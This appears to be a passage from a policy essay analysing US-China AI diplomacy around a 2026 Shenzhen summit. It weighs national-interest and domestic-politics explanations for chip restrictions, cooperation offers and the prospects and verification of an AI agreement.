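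The national-interest account explains this promise better. President Biden had already agreed with Xi in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, so presidents from rival parties, with different supporters, have made similar commitments. Both armed forces also have reason to fear a war that a machine starts by mistake. But neither side can easily check what is inside the other's weapons, so the promise does not show that either leader would accept a burdensome limit. Changes to military rules and procurement contracts would show that willingness.

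Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, which Trump had partly allowed in 2025. This came soon after Huang abruptly resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A government might tighten its controls because it had discovered a security problem or because chip sales had become embarrassing. If internal documents showed that officials had drafted the restrictions before the scandal broke, embarrassment could not have been the reason.

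### Two readings of Beijing

Xi's public position was steadier than Trump's. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", urged governments to use open-source models and offered help to developing nations. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. After the September summit, The Express Tribune ran the headline *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Xi promoted cooperation again before the Shenzhen meeting, while American chip restrictions were still in place (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

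All of this could serve the Chinese national interest. A country that is behind and cannot freely buy the best chips gains if others adopt its free AI models, and international rules would probably constrain the leading country most. Roussel and colleagues' model includes cases where the leading country pauses and its rival races. In 2026 the public positions were reversed, as the leading country resisted limits and the country behind asked for cooperation. But the model describes what countries do, and Xi could call for cooperation while racing as hard as he could.

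Xi also had personal reasons to take the same position. Hosting Trump and other leaders gave him prestige, and his party depends on controlling information, which gives it special reasons to want AI under human control. Trump's claim that China has no guardrails is wrong, because China has required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023.

Xi's steady policy fits both accounts, because neither a leader following the national interest nor one worried about rivals in his own party would have reason to change course over an American election. The party congress due in 2027 offers a better test. If Chinese licensing rules or computing budgets change in the months before it while American capabilities and chip controls stay the same, domestic politics is the more likely cause. If they change soon after a new American restriction, the more likely cause is rivalry with the United States.

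Historians could learn more from Politburo records, but they are unlikely to see them for decades. American claims are easier to check because courts, congressional investigators and former officials regularly make internal documents public. Researchers may therefore attribute American decisions to self-interest and Chinese decisions to strategy simply because they have more evidence from Washington.

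### What this means for an agreement

If national interest drives policy, an agreement becomes possible when both countries fear losing control of AI more than they fear losing the race, and it should survive a change of leader. The main obstacle is verification. Katzke and Futerman think monitors could tell a project to build superintelligence from ordinary civilian AI, because such a project would not be part of the wider economy. That looks doubtful after 2026, since the companies that build the most capable systems also sell them to ordinary customers.

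*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that countries may have a reason to cooperate when they see a race as a matter of survival, whereas contests over resources such as chips, talent and computing power are more likely to lead to war. It treats the AI race mainly as a contest over resources. On that view, the chip restrictions are a worse sign for an agreement than alarming talk about superintelligence. The argument rests on historical cases, and countries that think their survival is at stake have also fought.

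If political survival drives policy, both leaders have to keep gaining from an agreement for it to last. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in January 2029. If each new president had a 30% chance of dropping the agreement, it would have about an even chance of surviving the next two. A treaty approved by two thirds of the Senate would be harder to abandon, but Trump would need support from both parties to get one.

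China could also make restraint more attractive to an American president by offering him something he wants. In Shenzhen, Trump asked Xi to do more for American farmers. George Chen, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, said that a farm deal would be easier to reach than one on AI or chips, and that it could help Trump after his party's losses in farming states. Jackson and Morelli's model of war allows this kind of payment. A president with a strong political bias might accept limits on AI in return for soybean purchases worth little to the country as a whole, and might abandon the limits when the purchases stopped.

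The two governments have extended their trade truce until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the national-interest account implies that the channel for AI incidents should stay open, because a trade dispute does not make accidents less dangerous. If the channel mainly lets the two leaders take credit for appearing to get along, they are likely to let it lapse.
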